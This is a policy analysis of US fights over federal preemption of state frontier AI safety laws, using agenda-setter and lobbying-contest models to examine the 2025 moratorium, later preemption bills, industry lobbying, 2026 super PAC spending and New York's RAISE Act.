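Congress could displace all three state safety laws with a single federal statute. But legislators can vote only on the proposals put before them, so a company that wants weaker rules may gain more from persuading one committee chair than dozens of ordinary members. The chair's power to decide what comes to a vote is called agenda control, and economists have a simple model of how much it is worth.

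### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local votes on public spending. For example, a school board that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget that residents can accept or reject but can't amend. Suppose the voter in the middle would like to spend $8 million, and rejection leaves the schools with $5 million. If she dislikes overspending as much as underspending, she will accept anything up to $11 million, which is as far above her ideal as $5 million is below it. The board can get more when the fallback is worse, so if rejection leaves the schools with nothing, she will accept up to $16 million.

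A change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget was often left with little or no money from local taxes. From 1987 to 1990, it could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

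A legislator whose ideal rule is m accepts any offer no farther from m than the existing rule q, so the person who sets the agenda can move policy as far as 2m − q. Suppose that safety rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. State rules are at 6, the median legislator wants 4, and a committee chair wants 1. The weakest federal law the chair can pass is at 2. If the state rules were at 5, the weakest she could pass would be at 3. Stricter state rules let her pass a weaker federal law because the median legislator is more eager to replace them.

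The chair does less well if other members can amend her bill. Hitt, Volden and Wiseman (2014), in *Spatial Models of Legislative Effectiveness*, explain that the median legislator can then rewrite it to match her own ideal. The chair can still block the bill, and will if she prefers the existing rules to the median legislator's version.

Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate. Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the decisive legislator is often the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. Suppose the 60th senator the chair needs prefers rules at 5. With state rules at 6, that senator will accept nothing below 4.

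| State rules now | No amendments, simple majority | Amendments allowed, simple majority | No amendments, 60 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (chair blocks) | 3 (chair blocks) | 3 (chair blocks) |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 (no bill can pass) |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A chair who wants weak federal rules should look for a bill that needs only a simple majority and that nobody can amend. If state rules are already weak, she should do nothing.

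### The case for one rule and the case for fifty

Supporters of a national rule first point to laws that impose conflicting duties. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade association whose European branch lobbied for the EU's delay. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Companies can't resolve that conflict by obeying the strictest law, but they can do so when only the reporting deadlines differ, since a developer that reports within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

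Schruers also argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, although the frontier safety laws mostly exempt small companies. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

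A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if developers build their products around California's rules because its market is so large, people in smaller states live under laws they had no vote on. The paper also questions whether states can hire enough technical staff to enforce such laws.

On the other side, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, says states have acted because Congress hasn't. He calls them "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. If Illinois's audits prove expensive and useless, other states can avoid them, whereas a mistake in a federal law affects everyone. The argument is weaker for frontier models than for most things states regulate. If a developer follows the same procedures everywhere, researchers have no unregulated state for comparison, and catastrophes are too rare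 to show which state's rules prevent them best. States could still learn what audits cost and whether incident reports are useful.

The better argument for state law is that it provides a check when Congress fails to act. In the table's first row, a chair who likes weak rules can keep them in place by never holding a vote, even if most members want stricter ones. But she can't stop a state legislature from acting unless Congress has already barred states from doing so.

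The two cases are partly compatible. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. That would give companies a single standard without weakening protections. A company that wants only consistency should be willing to accept such a law, while one that wants weaker rules would oppose it. *Law Proofing the Future* rejects both approaches, arguing that general laws against fraud and negligence already work and that technology-specific statutes invite capture at any level of government.

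### The ten-year moratorium

Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, and some prominent technology leaders welcomed it, according to WPLN. Google and OpenAI had already asked the White House that spring for federal protection from state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium as too blunt.

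House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. It was a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but, under the Byrd Rule, can include only provisions that affect the budget. An outright ban would probably have broken that rule, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, as Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explains.

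The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this approach but then reconsidered the amount of money involved. She allowed conditions only on a new $500 million fund, not on the existing $42 billion programme, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). If the states had shared the fund equally, California could have kept all its AI laws by giving up $10 million.

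The provision still drew opposition from legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that it would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain laws. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported on 30 June that the Republicans seemed closer to keeping the provision in this form.

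Blackburn abandoned the deal within hours. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell offered an amendment whose operative text in the U.S. Senate's copy is "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50 later that day, with the vice president breaking the tie.

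### Why it lost so badly

The moratorium had support from a committee chair, House leaders and much of the industry, so it should have been a good case for the setter model. It failed partly because Cruz lacked the power that an agenda setter has in the model. A reconciliation bill avoids the 60-vote hurdle, but senators may offer almost unlimited amendments to it. If they could only have accepted or rejected the whole bill, a Republican who disliked the moratorium would have had to vote against tax cuts to stop it. Blackburn's amendment let her colleagues remove the moratorium and keep the tax cuts.

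The vote also casts doubt on the assumption that the median senator found state rules too strict. No state had a frontier safety law at the time, since Newsom didn't sign SB 53 until that September. If state rules were at 3 and the median senator wanted 4, she would have rejected anything weaker. But this explanation is hard to test, because nobody can observe a senator's ideal point, so a defender of the model can always choose one that fits the result.

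A single scale of strictness also leaves out much of what senators were deciding. The moratorium covered deepfakes, robocalls and children's safety as well as frontier models, and it raised the question of what states may decide. A senator could want light rules for AI developers and still object to Congress overruling Tennessee. Romer and Rosenthal warned in 1978 that legislatures offer more room than referendums for making deals and proposing alternatives. Rosenthal later wrote that the setter model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics (Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*).

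The opponents were also well organised. Olson would have expected a scattered public to lose to the industry, but governors and attorneys general opposed the industry too. They stood to lose some of their own powers and could easily reach their senators.

None of this explains the size of the defeat. Republicans held 53 seats, so if the 47 Democrats stayed united, only four Republicans had to join them. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes the opposition as a handful of Republicans. Once the provision was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The 99 votes are therefore poor evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, and the vote may have been close if held a day earlier.

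The result is mixed evidence for the corrosive-capture theory. As the theory predicts, the industry's allies brought a weak rule to the Senate floor without offering any federal safety duties in return, but they couldn't get it passed.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea. Technology companies and investors were asking for a national standard, some of them through super PACs. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and members who opposed preemption would have had to vote against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay. The bill could therefore have served the same purpose as a low fallback in an Oregon school vote.

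But a bill like that also needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and its negotiators have little reason to risk it over an unrelated dispute. Members of both parties objected to adding preemption, and in early December Scalise said that Republican leaders would look for another bill to carry it. The final text left preemption out, so the provision never came to a vote and there is no roll call for this attempt.

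Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

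A lawsuit can still change a state's decision before any judge rules. A legislature that fears losing an entire law may prefer to replace it with a weaker one. Colorado may be an example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC said that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. But the lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Polis had worried from the start that the original law would deter the industry.

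The White House also influenced at least one state's agenda directly. Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Local issues may have decided that race, but sponsoring the bill evidently didn't stop most Republican primary voters from choosing him.

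In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the proposal and continued to oppose state bills. In May CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

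### Bills with something in exchange

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal measures in return. It would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have extended a law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

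Hitt and colleagues explain why a sponsor adds such things. In their model, a legislator's satisfaction with a policy y is −(m − y)² + g, where m is the legislator's ideal policy and g stands for qualities that every member values, such as a practical design or popularity with voters. In the earlier example, state rules at 6 give the median legislator −4, and the chair's ideal law at 1 gives her −9, so she will vote for that law only if its quality is worth at least 5. An extension of the cybersecurity law might supply some of that quality, since members of both parties can support it. The audits instead make the bill itself stricter. The moratorium offered hardly any quality or strictness.

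Despite the concessions, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia later called three years "a lifetime in AI" when discussing such a freeze.

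On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt new state duties only in the three main areas that the state safety laws cover. It would not preempt laws that protect minors, which had been one of Blackburn's main concerns, and it would leave states free to regulate the people and businesses that use AI. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

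On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a further change, "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. If the federal floor were at 5 and California stayed at 6, a state with no rules would rise to 5, but a developer that sells everywhere would still have to meet California's 6. The industry would therefore get little of the relief it has asked for.

From May 2025 to November 2026, the sponsors of preemption weakened their proposal from a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze, then to a limit in three areas, and finally to a floor. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that if one person can keep making proposals, she gets her favourite policy whatever the starting point, even when voters see what she is doing. This requires that, until she gets it, she can always find a change that both she and a majority prefer.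 The theorem doesn't fit preemption because no one person controlled the agenda. Cruz, Scalise, the White House, Obernolte and Trahan each had a turn setting it, and most of their routes required more than a simple majority.

### After the November elections

Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so they can block a vote on any bill that weakens state rules. They may still struggle to agree on who sets the agenda, because incoming committee leaders who want to protect their own jurisdictions are resisting a proposed select panel on AI.

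Passing a stricter law will be harder than blocking a weaker one. Suppose the new chair wants rules at 8, the median legislator now wants 7, and state rules are at 6. The chair could pass her ideal law by simple majority. But if she needs 60 votes in the Senate and the 60th senator wants 6.5, the chair can get only 7. Trump could also veto the bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without those votes, the veto would stand and state rules would stay at 6.

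At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to do something, but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session.

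## Whether lobbying and campaign money decide the outcome

Companies can also spend money to change how legislators vote, or who the legislators are. How much a company should spend depends on what a favourable decision is worth to it and on how much its opponents spend. In a 1980 paper, Tullock treated the problem as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

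### A contest for a billion dollars

Suppose two companies want opposite decisions from Congress, and winning is worth V to either of them. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected profit is

Vx/(x + y) − x

Suppose two identical rivals lobby for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. Because the rivals are identical, x equals y, so each spends V/4. If V is $1 billion, each spends $250 million for an even chance of winning, and its expected profit is $250 million. If both had spent $1 million, each would have had the same chance and saved $249 million, but either could then have gained by spending more.

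Real companies spend far less than this. In 1972 Tullock remarked on how little they spend, and in 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder published "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" Defence companies, for example, gave about $13 million to federal candidates and parties for the 2000 elections, when the government was spending more than $130 billion a year on defence procurement. The article also reviews about 40 studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Individuals supply most campaign money, and the article concludes that they give mostly because they like taking part in politics, not because they expect a return.

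AI developers also spend little compared with what is at stake. Anthropic has been seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A rule that lowered that valuation by 0.1 percent would cost Anthropic's owners $1.5 billion. Under Tullock's formula, Anthropic and an equal rival would each spend $375 million. Anthropic spent $5.6 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

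One possible reason is that extra money buys little. Tullock allowed for this by raising each side's spending to a power r. The first company then wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), and two equal rivals spend rV/4 each. When r is 1, a company that spends twice as much as its rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. When r is 0.1, its chance is 52 percent, and two equal rivals should each spend only $25 million on the $1 billion prize.

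Small budgets can also mean that one side faces little opposition. Suppose a safety rule would cost developers $1 billion, while the campaigners who want it can spend only as if it were worth $100 million to them. In Tullock's contest (with r again set to 1), the developers then spend about $83 million, the campaigners spend about $8 million, and the developers win ten times out of eleven. Total spending can therefore be low because money hardly affects the outcome, or because the industry has so little opposition that it nearly always wins.

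### Pressure from both sides

Gary Becker, a colleague of Stigler and Peltzman at Chicago, gave a more hopeful account in 1983. In his model, one group gains from a policy and another loses, and each applies political pressure until the burden of applying more would outweigh the benefit. The outcome depends on how much pressure each group applies relative to the other, so a badly organised group can still win if its opponents are worse organised.

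His main result is that the more waste a policy causes, the more resistance it meets relative to its support. Suppose loosening a safety rule slightly would save developers $10 million and cost the public $11 million, and loosening it further would save developers another $10 million but cost the public another $40 million. Developers have the same reason to push for each change, but the public has nearly four times as much reason to resist the second. Lobbying should therefore tend to stop before rules become very harmful, and a rule that does much more good than it costs should attract strong support.

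However, Becker found, like Olson, that successful groups tend to be small compared with the group that pays. His result about waste depends on people knowing how much a policy harms them. Someone who has never heard of a weakened testing rule won't resist it, however much harm it may do. Becker gave voters little independent role because he thought pressure groups could shape voters' beliefs.

### What the companies report spending

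Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI started in 2023 (Axios, *2024 tech lobbying in review*, 2025), and Anthropic registered the same year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). Most of the 2025 totals below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

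| Company | Early spending | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023; $1.7 million in 2024 | About $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 in July–September 2023 | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 in 2024 | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Google | $3 million in July–September 2023 | $13.1 million, including sister companies | $5.3 million, including sister companies |
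| Meta | $5.1 million in July–September 2023 | $26.3 million | $6 million |

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, which Infobae describes as a record for each. The older companies still spend far more. Meta reported $7.1 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had spent in its whole history by then, which was about $6 million based on the Revolving Door Project's total for 2023 to 2025 plus $1 million for that quarter.

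These figures are less precise than they look. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Google's spending at $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, a figure that leaves out the other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Counts of Nvidia's spending in 2025 range from $4.9 million to $6 million. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, so their totals aren't strictly comparable.

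A standard federal lobbying filing, such as OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025, lists the total spent, the issues discussed and the government bodies contacted. A company doesn't have to divide the total by issue or disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill. Lobbying of state governments, such as California's and New York's, is recorded separately by the states. The totals that OpenAI and Anthropic report also exclude donations to candidates, grants to think tanks and most advertising aimed at the public. A chief executive who spends little of their time on lobbying can meet senators without registering as a lobbyist.

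Companies don't break down the total, so nobody can tell how much of the increase concerned safety rules. Anthropic's spending rose during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and rose again after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June. In the third quarter it also lobbied on children's online safety and on who should pay for data centres' electricity. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2020. But the count treats someone who mentioned AI once while lobbying about copyright the same as someone who spent the year trying to weaken a safety bill.

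### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Elections drew much more money than lobbying did. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules to replace state ones, while Public First wanted stricter rules and opposed federal preemption of state laws.

Leading the Future had received $125.79 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). More than 99 percent of the money came from five donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but Andreessen Horowitz owns a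 large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). Much of the rest came from donors whose names aren't public, so the side that campaigns for transparency from AI companies is less open about its own funding than its opponents are. The Intercept reported that Anthropic gave on condition that the nonprofit not use the money on elections, according to HR NEWS (2026). That condition does little to separate Anthropic from the election spending, because its $40 million can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave more of the remaining money for candidates.

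Meta set up its own super PACs. One of them pledged tens of millions of dollars to state candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

### How much the networks spent

After the election, Bloomberg reported (via NDTV Profit) that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won.

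Counts based on election filings total about $35 million, which is $19 million less than Bloomberg's figure. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Intercept found that it had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October.

Much of the difference may be spending that didn't support or oppose a candidate for Congress. In 2025 the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule, and it later spent more than $5 million on ads in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Leading the Future also spent $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. These sums come to about $17 million, which is close to the difference. But Bloomberg's report doesn't break down its total, so the match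 could be a coincidence.

Public First's figures are harder to reconcile. The Intercept counted $50.7 million of primary spending by the two networks together, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. It had spent only another $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. A further $3 million went to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in the House. Outsiders can't trace the rest of the $63 million, more than $30 million, to particular races.

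Other published totals differ mostly because they cover different periods or groups. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) counted $44 million from the two networks by the end of June. Newsweek counted $29 million, but it included only groups that promote the industry and excluded nonprofits, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026).

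### Why the win rates show little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but Leading the Future mostly backed people who were already likely to win. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates ran in seats their party wins 97 percent of the time and the other eight ran in evenly matched races (the split is invented). They would win about 43 seats on average even if the group spent nothing, slightly more than the 41 that Bloomberg counted.

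Money can matter more in a primary for a safe seat, because the winner will usually go to Congress. Leading the Future spent heavily on such primaries, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. In Montana, one of its committees spent $877,000 on ads for Aaron Flint, who won his Republican primary by 30 points. Donald Trump had also endorsed him, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Flint then lost the general election.

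The defeats don't prove that money is useless either. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. But the best-known losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost even though Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on her, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. She might have lost by more without that spending.

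In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt found a better way to measure the effect of campaign money. He compared House elections in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once, so that differences in their appeal mostly canceled out. Spending an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point. Advertising may have more effect in primaries, where voters often know less about the candidates and can't choose by party.

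Groups may also gain by frightening politicians they never spend money against. A committee with $8 million to spend can target one legislator, but 100 others may fear being next. Leading the Future modeled this approach on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Crypto money helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he won in 2026 although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). During the second campaign, however, he softened his criticism and said crypto had a role in the economy, so the industry may still have changed his position.

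Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that the candidate will support the donors' policies. After Leading the Future spent $2 million in Florida, Byron Donalds, the candidate it had helped, came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

### The New York primary

The clearest attempt to make an example of a politician was aimed at Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He entered the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan in October 2025, and Leading the Future named him as its first target the next month.

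Its network spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million for him according to Bloomberg, or about $13 million according to election filings. Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent to Micah Lasher's 39.1 percent.

The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race, although the group claimed an important victory. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on his campaign. If the $8 million moved 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, it accounted for the whole margin. But it may also have helped Bores by letting him present himself as the candidate that AI billionaires feared. He said later that the attacks "really served to elevate the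 issue of AI", though a losing candidate has reason to see it that way.

If the campaign against Bores was meant to discourage other politicians, there is little sign that it worked in the states. Governor Hochul signed his bill a month after Leading the Future announced the campaign, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 less than two weeks after Bores lost. Both bills were easy to sign, since Hochul had obtained amendments to the first and OpenAI supported the second. Some legislators may have quietly dropped stricter bills, which would leave no record.

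The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

### When voters are watching

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. Few voters cared about them, so politicians deferred to managers, who understood the subject and had the strongest views on it. Executive pay angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to defy business. On this view, a company's expertise and contacts matter most on questions few voters follow, so Becker's pressure groups have less control over subjects voters already care about.

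AI had become a subject of that kind by November 2026. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their vote, but this probably exaggerates how many people voted on AI. A subject looks more important when people are asked about it alone than when they rank it among their other concerns, and earlier polls had found AI well down the list.

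The Intercept found that the two networks largely stopped spending after the primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, although Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. The Intercept argues that the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI had become. That fits Culpepper's argument, but it doesn't explain why Public First pulled back too, since voters' worries should have helped its candidates. Both networks may have thought money had more effect in primaries, which is the reason TechCrunch gave for Leading the Future.

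The networks also tried to avoid the subject of AI in their own campaigns. The Los Angeles Times describes an advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah that quoted Trump's praise of her, and another that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Public First supported Maloy, so the pro-regulation side also seems to have doubted that AI was the best issue for winning votes.

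Public attention won't reach every decision. A voter furious about a data centre is unlikely to follow how California defines a competent auditor or whether it raises a computing threshold, but the companies will follow both closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported record lobbying in the same months that the super PACs were cutting back, which is what one would expect from Culpepper's argument if companies were moving to quieter methods. But those companies aren't the same as the super PACs' donors, and security incidents that summer gave them other reasons to talk to officials.

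### An industry on both sides

Becker's model and most accounts of capture set an industry against the people who pay for what it wants. In 2026, however, Anthropic helped fund one network, while OpenAI's president and one of its investors funded the other. The two networks spent similar amounts, according to Bloomberg's figures. In Tullock's contest model, equal spending leaves each side with the same chance as if neither had spent anything. When spending by one part of the industry offsets spending by another, people with less money, such as governors or a data centre's neighbours, have more influence on the result.

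This makes it hard to argue that a united industry is buying weak rules. But it doesn't mean that the public has the influence instead, because both networks rely largely on AI money and promote the technology. If Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted penalties to stay low, neither network would have much reason to campaign for higher ones. A theory that treats industry as a single interest should therefore explain outcomes best on questions where the leading developers agree.

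Even one company can be hard to treat as a single interest. OpenAI supported the Illinois audits and later called for mandatory national rules. But its president funded a group that wanted light regulation, and its employees protested his donations.

The split also makes it easier to block laws than to pass them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold helps his group stop a strict federal law, but preemption usually needs 60 votes too, so Public First's allies can block it. If each side can only block the other, the state laws stay in force, which suits Public First much better than Leading the Future.

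## How to tell capture from legitimate influence, and what self-interest fails to explain

A critic can call a developer's support for a strict safety rule entry-barrier capture, and its opposition to the same rule corrosive capture. But if both responses are evidence of capture, no response could be evidence against it. Silence wouldn't clear the company either, since it might be lobbying in private.

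Stigler's method had a similar weakness. He recommended inferring a law's real purpose from who benefited. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone looking for winners will almost certainly find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he inferred that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. He may have been right, but the firms might also have stopped asking because the rule was popular, or because the political system made any rule hard to change.

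### A test that capture can fail

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that other people can dispute and that could turn out to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry to bring about the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

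Under this test, a company's statements about a bill can't establish whether capture has occurred. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires that industry divert regulation "consistently or repeatedly", so a single concession isn't enough.

The third requirement is hard to meet because companies rarely publish their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases, since they think false diagnoses are much more common. Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same book, adds that a rule may match an industry's wishes for an innocent reason, such as the industry's interest coinciding with the public's on that question. Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the evidence even for the old airline regulator, which they think comes closest to meeting all three requirements.

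### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a good case for the test because its safety law became noticeably weaker between the legislature's vote and the final text. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing it with the exact wording of California's weaker law, and legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the original text that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The agreed changes weren't yet part of the law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains.

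The first column below comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the last comes from the Senate's text of the 2026 amendments.

| | Passed in June 2025 | At signing in December 2025 | Amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same test in the signed text | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
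| Dangerous models | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same ban in the signed text | No such ban; developers describe how they review risks before deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | 72 hours kept in the agreement | Within 72 hours, but mostly after harm has occurred |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | Cut to $1 million and $3 million by agreement | $1 million, then $3 million |
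| Enforcement | Attorney general, through penalties and injunctions | New office in the Department of Financial Services agreed | The new office makes rules; the attorney general seeks penalties |

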